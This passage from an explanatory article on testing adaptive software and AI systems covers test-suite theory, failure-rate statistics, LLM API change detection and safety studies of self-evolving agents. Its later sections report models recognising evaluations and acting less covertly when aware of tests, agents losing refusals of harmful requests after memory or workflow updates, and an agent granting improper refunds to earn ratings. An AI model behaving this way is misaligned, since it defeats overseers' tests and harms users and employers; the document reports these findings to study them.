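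*Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to machines that can be in several states at once or that attach numerical weights to their moves. One example accepts a string of a's and b's if the letter n places before the last is an a. An ordinary machine for this task must store the last n + 1 letters, which takes 2^(n+1) states. A non-deterministic machine, which follows several possible paths and accepts if any of them succeeds, needs only n + 2 states. For n = 20, an ordinary state cover needs 2,097,152 sequences, while the new method needs 22 because it can treat a large set of states as a union of sets it has already reached.

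The saving comes with a different fault domain. In the example with n = 2, it includes only ordinary machines with at most four states, but it also includes non-deterministic machines that the usual method leaves out. These machines always give the same answer to the same string, even though they are called non-deterministic. For systems whose answers vary at random, such as language models, Kocsis and colleagues say that the theory applies but needs more work, because it requires the exact distribution of outputs for each test, which a tester can only estimate from samples.

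### Programs that obey an equation

A tester may know little about a program's states but know an equation that the correct function obeys. Let f be a function that takes a string of n bits and returns one bit. It is *linear* if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y, where + adds corresponding bits, with 1 + 1 = 0. One example is the parity bit, which is 1 when a string contains an odd number of 1s. Every string is a sum of strings that contain a single 1, so the values on those n strings determine a linear function. If a tester could assume that a program for 64-bit strings was linear, 64 tests would settle all 1.8 × 10^19 inputs.

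*Self-Testing/Correcting with Applications to Numerical Problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1990) showed how to test that assumption. The tester picks x and y independently at random, runs the program f on x, y and x + y, and rejects it if f(x) + f(y) differs from f(x + y). The check compares the program's answers with one another, so it needs no reference model.

Let ε be the fraction of inputs on which f differs from the linear function closest to it. Then each round rejects f with probability at least ε. (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's own bound was somewhat weaker, and later work improved it for functions of bits.) The proof compares f with every linear function L. Let c(L) be the fraction of inputs on which f and L agree, minus the fraction on which they disagree. For the closest L this is 1 − 2ε, and no other L has a larger value. Fourier analysis supplies two facts: the squares of all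 the c(L) add up to 1, and a round passes with probability

½ + ½ · Σ c(L)³.

The sum of the cubes is at most the largest c(L) times the sum of the squares, and this product is 1 − 2ε. A round therefore passes with probability at most 1 − ε, and m independent rounds all pass with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If f differs from every linear function on more than 1% of inputs, at least one of 459 rounds will fail with a probability of at least 99%. Those rounds take 1,377 runs of the program, regardless of the length of the strings.

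Passing these rounds is strong evidence that f is close to some linear function, but f may still differ from that function on some inputs. A program that is wrong on a single 64-bit string will almost certainly pass. The linear function may also be the wrong one. For example, a program that always returns 0 passes every round because the zero function is linear.

Users can get around the remaining errors by *self-correction*. To find the value of the nearby linear function at x, they pick a random string r and compute f(x + r) + f(r). If both answers are right, the r terms cancel and leave the value at x. Each of the two strings is individually uniformly random, so if f is wrong on 1% of inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over 11 choices of r is wrong less than once in ten million. This works for every x, including those on which the program always fails.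 The tester can also use it to find the linear function's values on the 64 strings with a single 1, and compare them with a reference to learn whether the program is close to the right function.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld built similar tests and corrections for integer multiplication and division, among other operations. But the approach requires knowing a suitable equation, and nobody has one for deciding whether an email is spam.

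### What adaptation does to these assumptions

The W-method allows for adaptation in principle, because learned parameters and stored memory are part of a system's state. A suite with a large enough k would cover every version the system could turn into. But a model with one million 32-bit parameters has 2^32,000,000 possible settings, a number with more than nine million digits. If the model can change any of its parameters in use, its size gives no tighter bound on its number of states, and any other memory raises that bound. Fixing an AI agent's parameters hardly helps if the agent can keep notes, since a single note of a thousand characters, drawn from a set of a hundred, has 10^2000 possible versions.

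These numbers exaggerate the problem somewhat, since many settings behave alike and the adaptation rule may never reach most of them, but a tester would still need to know a great deal about the rule to bring k down to 5. If the same million parameters never change, and the model keeps nothing else between inputs, it has only one state. Earlier inputs then don't affect how it responds to later ones, though there may still be too many possible inputs to test.

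The adaptive alarm's threshold can take 102 values that lead to different behavior, from 100 to 201, and once it reaches 201 the alarm never sounds again. The reference has one state, so a guarantee from the W-method would need k = 101 and more than 10^234 middle sequences. A limit on depth doesn't help either, because the threshold takes 101 readings to get from 100 to 201. Systems that learn from nearly every input have the same difficulty, because their distance from the starting state can keep growing for as long as people use them.

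The fault in the alarm is nevertheless easy to find. After a single reading of 95, it wrongly stays silent at 100. A suite for k = 1 tries every pair of readings, including this one. If the threshold rose only after fifty such near misses, no pair would reveal the fault. Suites built for a small k can be useful for testing adaptive systems, but mainly when adaptation goes wrong early.

All these suites also depend on a reliable reset, because each sequence must start in the same state. For software on the tester's own computer, restoring a saved copy may be enough. Resetting is harder if the system keeps some of its memory on another company's servers, or if a controller has adapted to a machine whose parts have since worn. Testers can sometimes use further inputs to return a system to an earlier state, but this is impossible with the alarm because no reading lowers its threshold.

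The linearity test needs no limit on states, but it assumes that all its queries go to one function. Suppose a program computes one linear function for x and y, then updates itself and computes a different one for x + y. Both versions are linear, yet the round fails half the time. A false pass is worse, and it can happen if the program changes after passing all 459 rounds. Self-correction also fails if the votes come from different versions. A tester who can copy the system can send each query to a fresh copy of the same version, but the result then applies only to that version.

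## Estimating a failure rate from sampled inputs

The linearity test limits how many inputs a program can get wrong, but it doesn't show that every output is correct. A tester with a reference model can find a similar limit for almost any program by drawing test inputs at random from the operational profile. Let p be the *failure rate*, the probability that the system gives a wrong output on an input from real use. A low failure rate is a weaker result than correctness on every input, but it is probably enough for a spam filter.

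### A bound from tests without a failure

A system with failure rate p passes one random test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is high, a long run without a failure is unlikely. The tester therefore rules out every value of p that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The remaining values satisfy

(1 − p)^n ≥ 0.05, which means p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

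If n tests all pass and n is large, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996. After 3,000 clean tests, p is at most about 0.001 with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05, and the tester needs about 4,600 clean tests to reach the same limit.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so the same 3,000 tests are enough for an alarm with 201 readings and for a circuit that multiplies 64-bit numbers.

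The 95% describes the method, not the particular system. If p is above the limit, the tests will reveal a failure at least 95% of the time. To say that p is probably below the limit, the tester also needs a view about which failure rates were plausible before testing. With many tests, that view often makes little difference. For example, if every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, the limit is still about 3/n.

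A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.0016 after 3,000 tests. If the tester repairs the fault, they can't delete the failed test from the record and go back to 3/n, because the repaired program is a different version from the one tested.

### What the bound assumes

The tests must be independent draws from the operational profile. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of inputs in future use must be identical to the distribution in the tests, not merely similar. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches a program into a maintenance mode, which stops it from doing its normal job. The supplier's records leave this mode out because it isn't part of ordinary operation. If one input in 1,000 is that combination in a new application, the failure rate there is at least 0.001, however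 long the supplier's record of failure-free operation.

The two distributions don't have to be identical. If, for every set of inputs, the probabilities they assign differ by at most δ, the two failure rates also differ by at most δ. A δ of 0.0001 could change a failure rate of 0.001 by at most a tenth, but it could raise a rate of one in a million about a hundredfold. Determining δ is harder. The Pentium fault showed that a different but quite ordinary kind of input can make failures far more common.

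The profile also includes environmental conditions that nobody thought to record. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software that its developer had deliberately designed not to depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer anyway, and the software soon stopped working properly.

The calculation also assumes a correct oracle. If the oracle detects only half of all failures, n clean tests limit p/2 rather than p, so the upper limit on p doubles to about 6/n. A tester who doesn't know what share of failures the oracle misses can't use the tests to set an upper limit on p.

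Finally, p must stay constant, both during the tests and afterwards. Ladkin and Littlewood require a program whose result on one job doesn't depend on anything left over from earlier jobs. They allow memory within a job. A safety system may record temperatures briefly to see whether they are rising too fast, provided it resets afterwards. The whole sequence of temperatures then counts as one input. Leftover memory can be hard to spot. The Linux kernel leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up and uses the contents to produce random numbers, so even a restart doesn't return it to a fixed state. An adaptive system keeps something from earlier jobs by definition, so the tester would have to sample whole histories instead of single inputs.

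These conditions rule out the common shortcut of dividing 3 by the number of failure-free hours in a company's logs, even if the logs show 100 million. Ladkin and Littlewood object that for an operating system, one "input" is everything that arrives between start-up and shutdown. Hardly any such sequence will occur twice, and they see no practical way to show that future sequences will follow the same distribution as past ones.

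### One failure in a billion hours

Critical systems on airliners often have a target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met this target would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10^-9 per 10-hour mission. Its mean time to failure is about 10^10 hours, so the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. Using the zero-failure bound would take longer, because it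 requires three times the mean time to failure without any failures, which is 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different route. Suppose that failures arrive at an unknown constant rate λ, and that the system has run for t₀ hours without one. The probability of this is e^(−λt₀). If all values of λ were equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the system survives a further t hours is

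t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give an even chance of surviving another thousand, and an even chance of surviving another billion requires a billion hours without failure. People who have other reasons to trust a system can claim more, but most of their confidence then comes from those reasons. In one of the paper's examples, an engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a median time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before testing starts.

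Testers can also measure how quickly a program improves as they repair its faults and extend the trend, but reaching a very low failure rate this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure rate had fallen to 0.00077 per input by the sixth bug. The fitted trend suggested that removing 23 bugs would be enough for a system that handles ten inputs a second. Finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years, since each remaining bug causes failures more rarely than the last. Similarly, in IBM's records on some of its large systems, about a third of the faults would each have appeared only once in 5,000 years of running.

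All these calculations assume a constant failure rate. In a footnote, Butler and Finelli say that a rate that varies with time would take even more testing. The tester would need a separate estimate for each moment of interest, and for each estimate would have to put the system in a random state appropriate to that moment before giving it random inputs. They were thinking of time within a mission. An adaptive system would need an estimate for each possible history, and there are far more possible histories than moments in a mission.

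### Modest claims

These numbers are discouraging only for very low failure rates. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that it is often practical to test enough to support a claim of at most one failure in a million inputs. At 99% confidence, this takes 4.61 million tests with no failures. His team tested a control program already in service at 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core computer could finish in under eight minutes. Running the reference model took up most of the test time. Ashmore concedes that the argument is much weaker for software that runs continuously, where the corresponding claim needs millions of hours of testing.

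By Butler and Finelli's formula, some systems are also much easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. They doubt that many real-time systems are like this, since systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, complain that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as 10^-4, on what testing can show. They had set none, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They add that computers are now fast enough to make very long tests feasible on some systems, where the main doubt is then whether the oracle and the test equipment are right.

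The safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station includes about 100,000 lines of code and was originally required to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) reports that the tests considered during licensing were not statistically representative of real demands, so they couldn't support that figure directly. Experts weighed them with other evidence and settled on a more modest claim of one in 1,000, which engineers found was enough when they re-examined the safety of the whole plant. After licensing, researchers ran a statistical test of about 46,000 demands, the number needed to support one in 10,000 at 99% confidence.

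The station also has a much simpler backup without software. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any design fault, and this is independent of whether the software fails on a given demand. If the software's failure probability is 10^-4 per demand, the chance that both fail is at most 10^-4 × 10^-2 = 10^-6. Littlewood finds this kind of independence more plausible than independence between two complex programs. The calculation gives a failure rate that would be hard to test directly, but the 1% has to come from analysing the backup's design.

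### A system that changes every week

Suppose a company updates its software every week and runs 10,000 fresh random tests on each new version. If a version passes them all, its failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

A year of such statements is less certain than any one of them. A version slightly worse than 3 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing, and the company tests 52 versions. If all of them were that bad, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. To be 95% confident that none of the year's statements is wrong, the company can divide the 5% among them and solve

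(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05/52,

which gives a limit of about 7 in 10,000 for each version.

The company needs the higher figure if it makes its statements week by week and rejects the versions that fail. It should then count the rejected versions too, so with 200 candidates the limit would be about 8 in 10,000. If it tested only 52 versions and all of them passed, 3 in 10,000 covers the whole year, because the worst version had less than a 5% chance of passing its own 10,000 tests if its failure rate was above that limit.

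Pooling the tests would be much better. Fifty-two clean runs make 520,000 tests, and if the failure rate never changed, the limit would be about 6 in a million. Even if the rate did change, the average of the 52 rates has the same limit, so the pooled tests are good evidence about the past year as a whole. They are much weaker evidence about the version now in use. If 51 versions were perfect and the latest failed 3 times in 10,000, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

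Pooling helps with the latest version only if there is a limit δ on how far one update can move the failure rate. If the latest rate is p, the rate j weeks earlier was at least p − jδ. Adding up the last m versions and applying the usual 5% rule gives

p ≤ 3/(10,000·m) + δ(m − 1)/2.

Including more versions reduces the first term but increases the second. The table shows the best compromise for several values of δ, with rates in failures per million inputs.

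| Largest change per update | Versions worth pooling | Limit for the latest version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 6 |
| 1 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 8 | 72 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 300 or more | 1 | 300 |

The weekly tests are far too coarse to establish a δ of one in a million, which would require knowledge of the update itself. Each time the adaptive alarm's threshold moves one step, the alarm stays silent at one more reading that should set it off, so its failure rate rises by the probability of that reading in use. For ordinary software repairs, Littlewood says there is no upper limit to the harm a bad repair can do. His cautious advice is to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the clean tests since the repair.

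### References with random outputs

So far each output has been either right or wrong. For language models, the tester may have to compare two distributions of answers instead, as Gao and colleagues do in their model equality test, using the statistic D.

D will rarely be exactly zero in a finite sample, even if the two sources are identical. The tester can therefore mix the two sets of answers, divide them at random into two new sets, and calculate D again. The tester repeats this many times and reports a difference if fewer than 5% of the random divisions give a D at least as large as the original.

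Gao and colleagues simulated tests of altered models, including some with less precise weights and some with a hidden statistical watermark in their text. The tests used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. The median detection rate was 77.4%, so a typical altered model would pass about 23% of the time.

They tested commercial services more cautiously, comparing each one with two acceptable versions of Meta's model, at full and 16-bit precision, and requiring a statistically significant difference from both at the 1% level. They repeated this on ten samples and flagged a service if at least half of the samples showed a difference. The flagged services included all those from the company Perplexity, whose version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A full check of a service cost less than a dollar per task.

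A pass here is weaker evidence than a series of right-or-wrong tests with no failures. It means only that these samples didn't reveal a difference, and it sets no upper limit on how often answers differ. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the method to three companies that resell access to well-known models, and warns that a pass doesn't certify that a seller is supplying the right model.

A pass also applies only to the model as it was when tested, since the provider can change it the next day. Faults can also appear without any intended change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) recall in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* that in 2025 errors in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded the answers of its Claude models for weeks before anyone detected the cause. At the peak, the errors affected 16% of requests to one model.

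Testing can be repeated, but running the test of Gao and colleagues every hour would cost about $146 a year for one service at GPT-4.1 prices. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that reduces this to 14 cents. The method sends the single letter "x" and records the probabilities the model gives to its possible first tokens. Because these probabilities fluctuate slightly between identical requests, it compares averages over several requests. In trials with 290 slightly altered models, it ranked an altered model as more different than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67% for the earlier test. The method works only where the provider reveals the probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway did so.

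They then checked 189 services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, which they could not independently confirm. The rate was 2.2 suspected changes per service per year at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. If changes arrive at random at these rates, the chance that a service has changed within a month of passing a test is about 17% at Fireworks and 6% at Chutes.

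The 2026 method of Chauvin and colleagues needs only the text of the answers. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which two possible first tokens have equal or nearly equal scores. The tester sets the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, as close to zero as the service allows. If the scores are exactly equal, each token appears half the time. If an update then raises one token's score by only 0.01, its probability at a temperature of 0.001 rises to 1/(1 + e^(−10)), or 99.995%. At a temperature of 1, it would rise only to 50.25%, which would be very hard to notice.

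The researchers find border inputs by sending random prompts three times each and keeping those that don't always get the same answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most commercial services. They tried the method on 131 services and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that use only text.

*You've Changed* (2025) compares linguistic features of longer texts sampled on two dates, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The method also detected some hidden changes to a model's instructions.

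Constant checking has the same problem as testing the 52 weekly versions. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year if nothing changed. To avoid this, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses *e-values*, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 if nothing has changed. A tester can multiply successive e-values and raise an alarm only when the product reaches 20. If nothing changes, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can check it as often as they like.

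These methods detect only changes in the answers the tester receives. A service that stores notes on each customer may answer the tester's standard prompts exactly as before, even though its answers to a long-standing customer have changed.

### Systems that recognise a test

Random sampling is also misleading if the system can detect when it is being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected the official emissions test. The cars passed in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would not have revealed this discrepancy, which researchers at West Virginia University had found by measuring emissions during ordinary driving.

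Suppose that a system recognises a fraction r of the tests and never fails on those, but fails on the rest at the same rate p as in use. Each test then reveals a failure with probability p(1 − r), so n tests without a failure give an upper bound on p of about 3/(n(1 − r)). If the system recognises 90% of 3,000 tests, the bound is 0.01 instead of 0.001. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no upper bound on p.

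Language models can often recognise tests without being programmed to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human judges and 50% for guessing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from deployment.

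Recognising a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* that it can. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly against its instructions, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased the model's awareness of being tested and more common when they reduced it, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. Correcting for this would require knowing r, and the written reasoning shows only the cases that the model mentions.

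## How adaptation weakens the evidence of past tests

Comparing an adaptive system with a reference model gives evidence about the version tested. To draw any conclusion about later versions, the tester also needs to know something about the adaptation rule.

Let θ stand for everything in the system that adaptation can change, such as a threshold, a set of learned parameters or a file of notes. When an input x arrives, the system gives the output

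y = f(θ, x)

and then replaces θ with

θ′ = U(θ, x, y),

where f is a fixed function and U is the adaptation rule. Starting from θ₀, a history of inputs takes the system through θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Tests with a reset before each input sample f at θ₀, while use samples it at whichever θ the history has produced.

Suppose the tests show that f(θ₀, x) matches the reference for every x. To conclude that a later version also matches, the tester must also assume that f(θ, x) equals f(θ₀, x) for every θ the system can reach, or at least that the two rarely differ. These tests can't support that assumption, because the update U acts only after each output and the reset between tests erases its effect. The results would be the same for any U, even one that disabled the system after its first input. Longer test sequences let U affect the outputs, but only along the sequences the tester tries. Conclusions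 about other sequences require a bound on what U can do.

### The alarm after a few near misses

For the alarm, θ is the threshold. If the tester resets it to 100 before each test, the alarm agrees with the reference on all 201 readings. In use, six readings of 95 raise the threshold to 106. Further readings of 95 don't raise it because they are more than 10 below it. The alarm is then silent at 103, where the reference sounds. That reading raises the threshold to 107, because 103 is within 10 of 106.

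A slow climb is worse, because the threshold rises with the readings. A reading of 99 raises the threshold to 101, a reading of 100 raises it to 102, and each later reading is also one below the threshold. By the time the level reaches 200, the reference has sounded 101 times and the alarm has never sounded.

Testing without resets doesn't reliably reveal the fault, because the result depends on the order of the tests. If the tester tries every reading from 0 up to 200, each one from 90 onwards is exactly 10 below the threshold and raises it, so the alarm misses all 101 readings that should set it off. If the tester goes from 200 down to 0, there are no mismatches, but the readings from 99 down to 95 raise the threshold to 105, so the alarm goes into service already silent at 100 to 104.

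A bound on U can restore the conclusion at some sites. A reading can raise the threshold to at most 11 above that reading. If the level at a site is always either 99 or lower, or 110 or higher, the threshold never passes 110 and the alarm agrees with the reference forever. This argument depends on the bound and on the levels that occur at the site, and the 201 tests supply only its starting point. A cap on the threshold would be a less demanding requirement.

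### Counting histories

A tester who doesn't know the rule has to consider whole histories of readings. There are about 10^23 (201^10) histories of ten readings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take over three million years.

Schumann and Taramarcaz make the general argument with a tree in which each node is a state and each branch is an input. A conventional system returns to the root when it finishes a job, so a tester can visit every leaf of a small tree or a random sample of leaves on a large one. An adaptive system starts its next job where the last one ended. Its paths never end, so there are no leaves to list, and its designers can't specify the right behaviour for every node in advance. A tester can follow only finitely many paths for a finite distance, and the adaptation may go wrong further along one of them or on an untested path.

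The argument is sound, but the problem is smaller than the size of the tree suggests. After ten readings, the alarm's threshold must be between 100 and 110, so all 10^23 histories lead to just 11 versions of the alarm. An alarm with a fixed threshold would have the same endless tree if nobody ever reset it, but every node would behave alike. The difficulty depends mainly on whether the tester knows enough about U to treat many histories as one.

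### A fixed program with more state

Because f and U never change, an adaptive system is a fixed program with θ in its memory. Treating it this way helps when θ is small and the tester can set it directly. For the alarm, a tester could try all 201 readings at each of the 102 thresholds that lead to different behaviour, checking both the output and the new threshold. These 20,502 tests would show what the alarm does after a history of any length.

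Without access to the threshold, the tester needs a W-method test suite, which is far too large to run even for this alarm. An agent that keeps notes has too many possible states to test, even if the tester can set them directly. Calling the system fixed is correct, but it doesn't give a usable bound on the number of states.

Testers may also have trouble finding all of θ. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a report from the developers of a health assistant called Kicker, describes an experiment in which they deleted an entry from an agent's memory and checked that it was gone from the database. After 11 idle minutes, an entry reappeared. The source material and conversation history remained, so the agent could extract the information again. The experiment didn't use the software's separate function for forgetting a subject completely.

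*Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which researchers edited an agent's instructions and added entries to its memory, then restored the instructions but kept the memory. The agent's earlier behaviour didn't return. The researchers couldn't tell whether the edit had a lasting effect or any additional text would have changed the answers, because they never restored the instructions and cleared the memory together. Either way, a tester who resets only part of θ may be testing a different version from the one they intended.

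### Improvement by the system's own measure

Adaptive systems are built to improve with use, but a tester can't assume that later versions will be at least as good as the one tested. *Adapting Quality Assurance to Adaptive Systems* (Gabor, Kiermeier and colleagues, 2018) defines a self-adaptive system as one in which each version meets every goal that earlier versions met and scores at least as well. The tester still has to find out whether a particular system fits that definition.

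Improvement also depends on the measure. If the alarm's designer counts only nuisance alarms, raising the threshold never makes the score worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes AI agents in similar terms, with θ consisting of a language model, its memory, its tools and its workflow (the steps it follows in a task). After each task, the rule updates θ using a record of the agent's actions and the feedback it received. The designer chooses the rule that gives the highest total score over many tasks, but anything the score leaves out may get worse.

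In one experiment, researchers let a program optimise an agent's workflow on ordinary coding problems for 20 rounds. The best workflow generated three answers independently and then combined them, which looks harmless. In a separate test, the agent refused 36.3% of requests for harmful code before the optimisation and 5.6% afterwards. The researchers found that the last step tended to choose the more detailed answer, which was sometimes the more harmful one.

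Even with a suitable measure, a system may have too little data to judge its own changes. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) edits a layer of its own neural network and compares its performance with and without the edit. One night, its own small tests showed an improvement that a larger set of reserved tasks didn't confirm. The researchers therefore also require a run on 256 reserved tasks each night. With this check, the agent improved in at least one respect, using about 8% fewer tokens per episode.

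### Testing whole histories

If single inputs are too short, the tester can treat a whole history as one test. This works when every history starts from the same θ₀ and the tester draws histories at random from those that occur in use. Mandrioli and Maggio (2021), in *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics*, run an adaptive program n times in randomly chosen conditions and record its worst performance. The probability that more than a fraction ε of future runs would be worse than this is at most

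β = (1 − ε)^n.

The formula is the one for tests without a failure, with "worse than the worst run so far" in place of "wrong".

One of their programs sends requests for medical assistance to several competing services, any of which may be unavailable, and learns which to prefer. In the worst of 500 simulated runs, a request needed 2.081 attempts on average. With ε = 0.02, β is 0.00004, so they can say with 99.996% confidence that at least 98% of such runs would do no worse.

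Another program directs city traffic. The researchers tested it in 300 simulated runs, each with between 800 and 1,200 cars and with random drivers, starting points and destinations. A run lasted 1,000 ticks, and the program could adapt every 100 ticks. In the worst run, trips took on average 3.02 times as long as they would on empty roads. Without adaptation the figure was 3.06, so the researchers advised the imaginary city to look for an alternative.

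Mandrioli and Maggio state that these traffic results no longer hold if the map, the interval between adaptations or the length of a run changes. A run of 1,000 ticks allows about ten adaptations. If a program keeps what it learns and the city leaves it running for a year, then for most of that year it will be running versions that none of the 300 runs reached.

Whether a test finds a problem can depend on how long it runs. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered past cases and the ratings it received, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 50. Between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings. By round 60 it had become much less safe. A tester who stopped after 50 rounds would have passed it.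 This was a small simulation, so round 60 has no wider significance.

Other changes appear much sooner. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 long coding sessions to measure whether language models lose their usual manner as a session goes on. The change could already be present at the first measurement, and could persist after the software had condensed the earlier conversation. A change in manner within one session is a different problem from the refunds, but the result suggests that no single length of run is right for every kind of change.

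The choice of environments matters just as much. Mandrioli and Maggio also tested methods for adapting a video encoder on 160 sports videos and grouped the results by resolution. For one method, the worst error in file size was about 40% greater on 1080-line videos than at any other resolution. A tester who had only lower and higher resolutions might have assumed that those tests covered 1080-line videos too.

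Designers make a system adaptive because they can't foresee all the conditions it will meet, yet testers need a representative sample of those conditions. Testers can record real operation instead of inventing the sample, but the recordings cover only conditions that have already occurred.

Schumann and Taramarcaz propose *structured simulation*, which tries the most likely conditions first. The tester starts with a simulation calibrated to real data and applies modifiers, each with its own probability. For example, if heavy traffic has a probability of 0.2 and a closed road 0.05, a scenario with both has a probability of 0.01. An algorithm runs the scenarios from most to least likely, so the most likely ones are done whenever the tester runs out of time.

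The method assumes that the modifiers are independent, which would be a serious mistake for the alarm. A steady climb from 99 to 108 is normal in a tank that fills slowly, but if all readings were independent and equally likely, it would be one of 10^23 equally improbable histories. The software that Schumann and Taramarcaz describe also tests each scenario in isolation, although they argue that adaptive systems need tests of whole sequences. They had designed sequence tests but not yet implemented them.

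Gabor and colleagues propose *scenario coevolution*, in which the test suite changes along with the system. A search program looks for situations that the current version handles badly. The developers can train the system on these, and the search must then find harder ones. Old scenarios remain in the suite so that a lost ability will be noticed, and testing continues after release. The method has no fixed run length or set of environments. It covers whatever the search has found and gives no probability that the search has missed something. Since the system may have trained on the scenarios, Gabor and colleagues advise keeping the data for the final test as separate as possible.

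### References that go out of date

Sometimes an adaptive system is supposed to depart from its reference. Suppose an aircraft loses part of a control surface on one wing. The controller must move the remaining surfaces further than it would on an intact aircraft to produce the roll rate the pilot wants. If the reference is a controller designed for the intact aircraft, the two controllers' commands will differ when the adaptation works and may match when it fails.

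Labels can go out of date in the same way. If a company's staff mark a supplier's messages as spam and the company later starts doing business with that supplier, a filter that learns to let the messages through will be correct, even though its decisions don't match the old labels.

A mismatch in these cases may mean a fault or a successful adaptation. The tester can build a new reference, but this often requires the knowledge that the system was supposed to acquire for itself. Alternatively, the tester can use a reference that states a goal or a limit. For the aircraft, the goal could be to roll at the commanded rate to within some tolerance, and the limit could be a maximum load on each surface. Both still apply after the damage. Mandrioli and Maggio similarly measure how long trips take without specifying the right route for each car. In scenario coevolution, a scenario normally records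 the system's behaviour, whether it met the goal and how well it scored, but the tester can omit the behaviour if only the result matters.

Goals are less strict than a full reference model, and a system can meet them in bad ways. The refund agent earned high ratings by giving away its employer's money. In another test by Shao and colleagues, a medical agent's memory linked reassurance with good feedback. When a user reported having been shot, the agent reassured the user and suggested deep breathing. A limit such as "no refunds outside the company's policy" would have caught the problem with the refund agent, but somebody has to think of such limits beforehand.

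Some references stay valid when a system adapts. If a tank becomes dangerous at 100, it is still dangerous at 100 after many near misses, so the alarm's mismatches with the reference are still errors.

### Safety before and after an agent gains experience

The best-known early case of adaptation going wrong is Tay, a chatbot that learned racist language from its users. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day. Tay wasn't an experiment, but researchers have since begun to run experiments that give AI agents the same safety tests before and after a period of adaptation.

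Shao and colleagues gave an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B a set of software repair tasks. The agent worked through them for three rounds and wrote summaries of the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the tasks and 54.4% with the summaries in its prompt, although the model's parameters had not changed. When the researchers told it to treat the summaries only as references and make its own decision, it refused 66.9%.

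Learning from harmless tasks other than code repair can also make agents more likely to carry out harmful requests. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with fixed parameters on web and household tasks. The agents built up memories from harmless tasks only, then received harmful requests along with the three most relevant memories. All seven models carried out more harmful requests than before on each of three test sets.

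A longer prompt might weaken a model's refusals whatever the prompt contains. The researchers checked this by replacing the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser requests that each model carried out.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17 | 22 | 17 |
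| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
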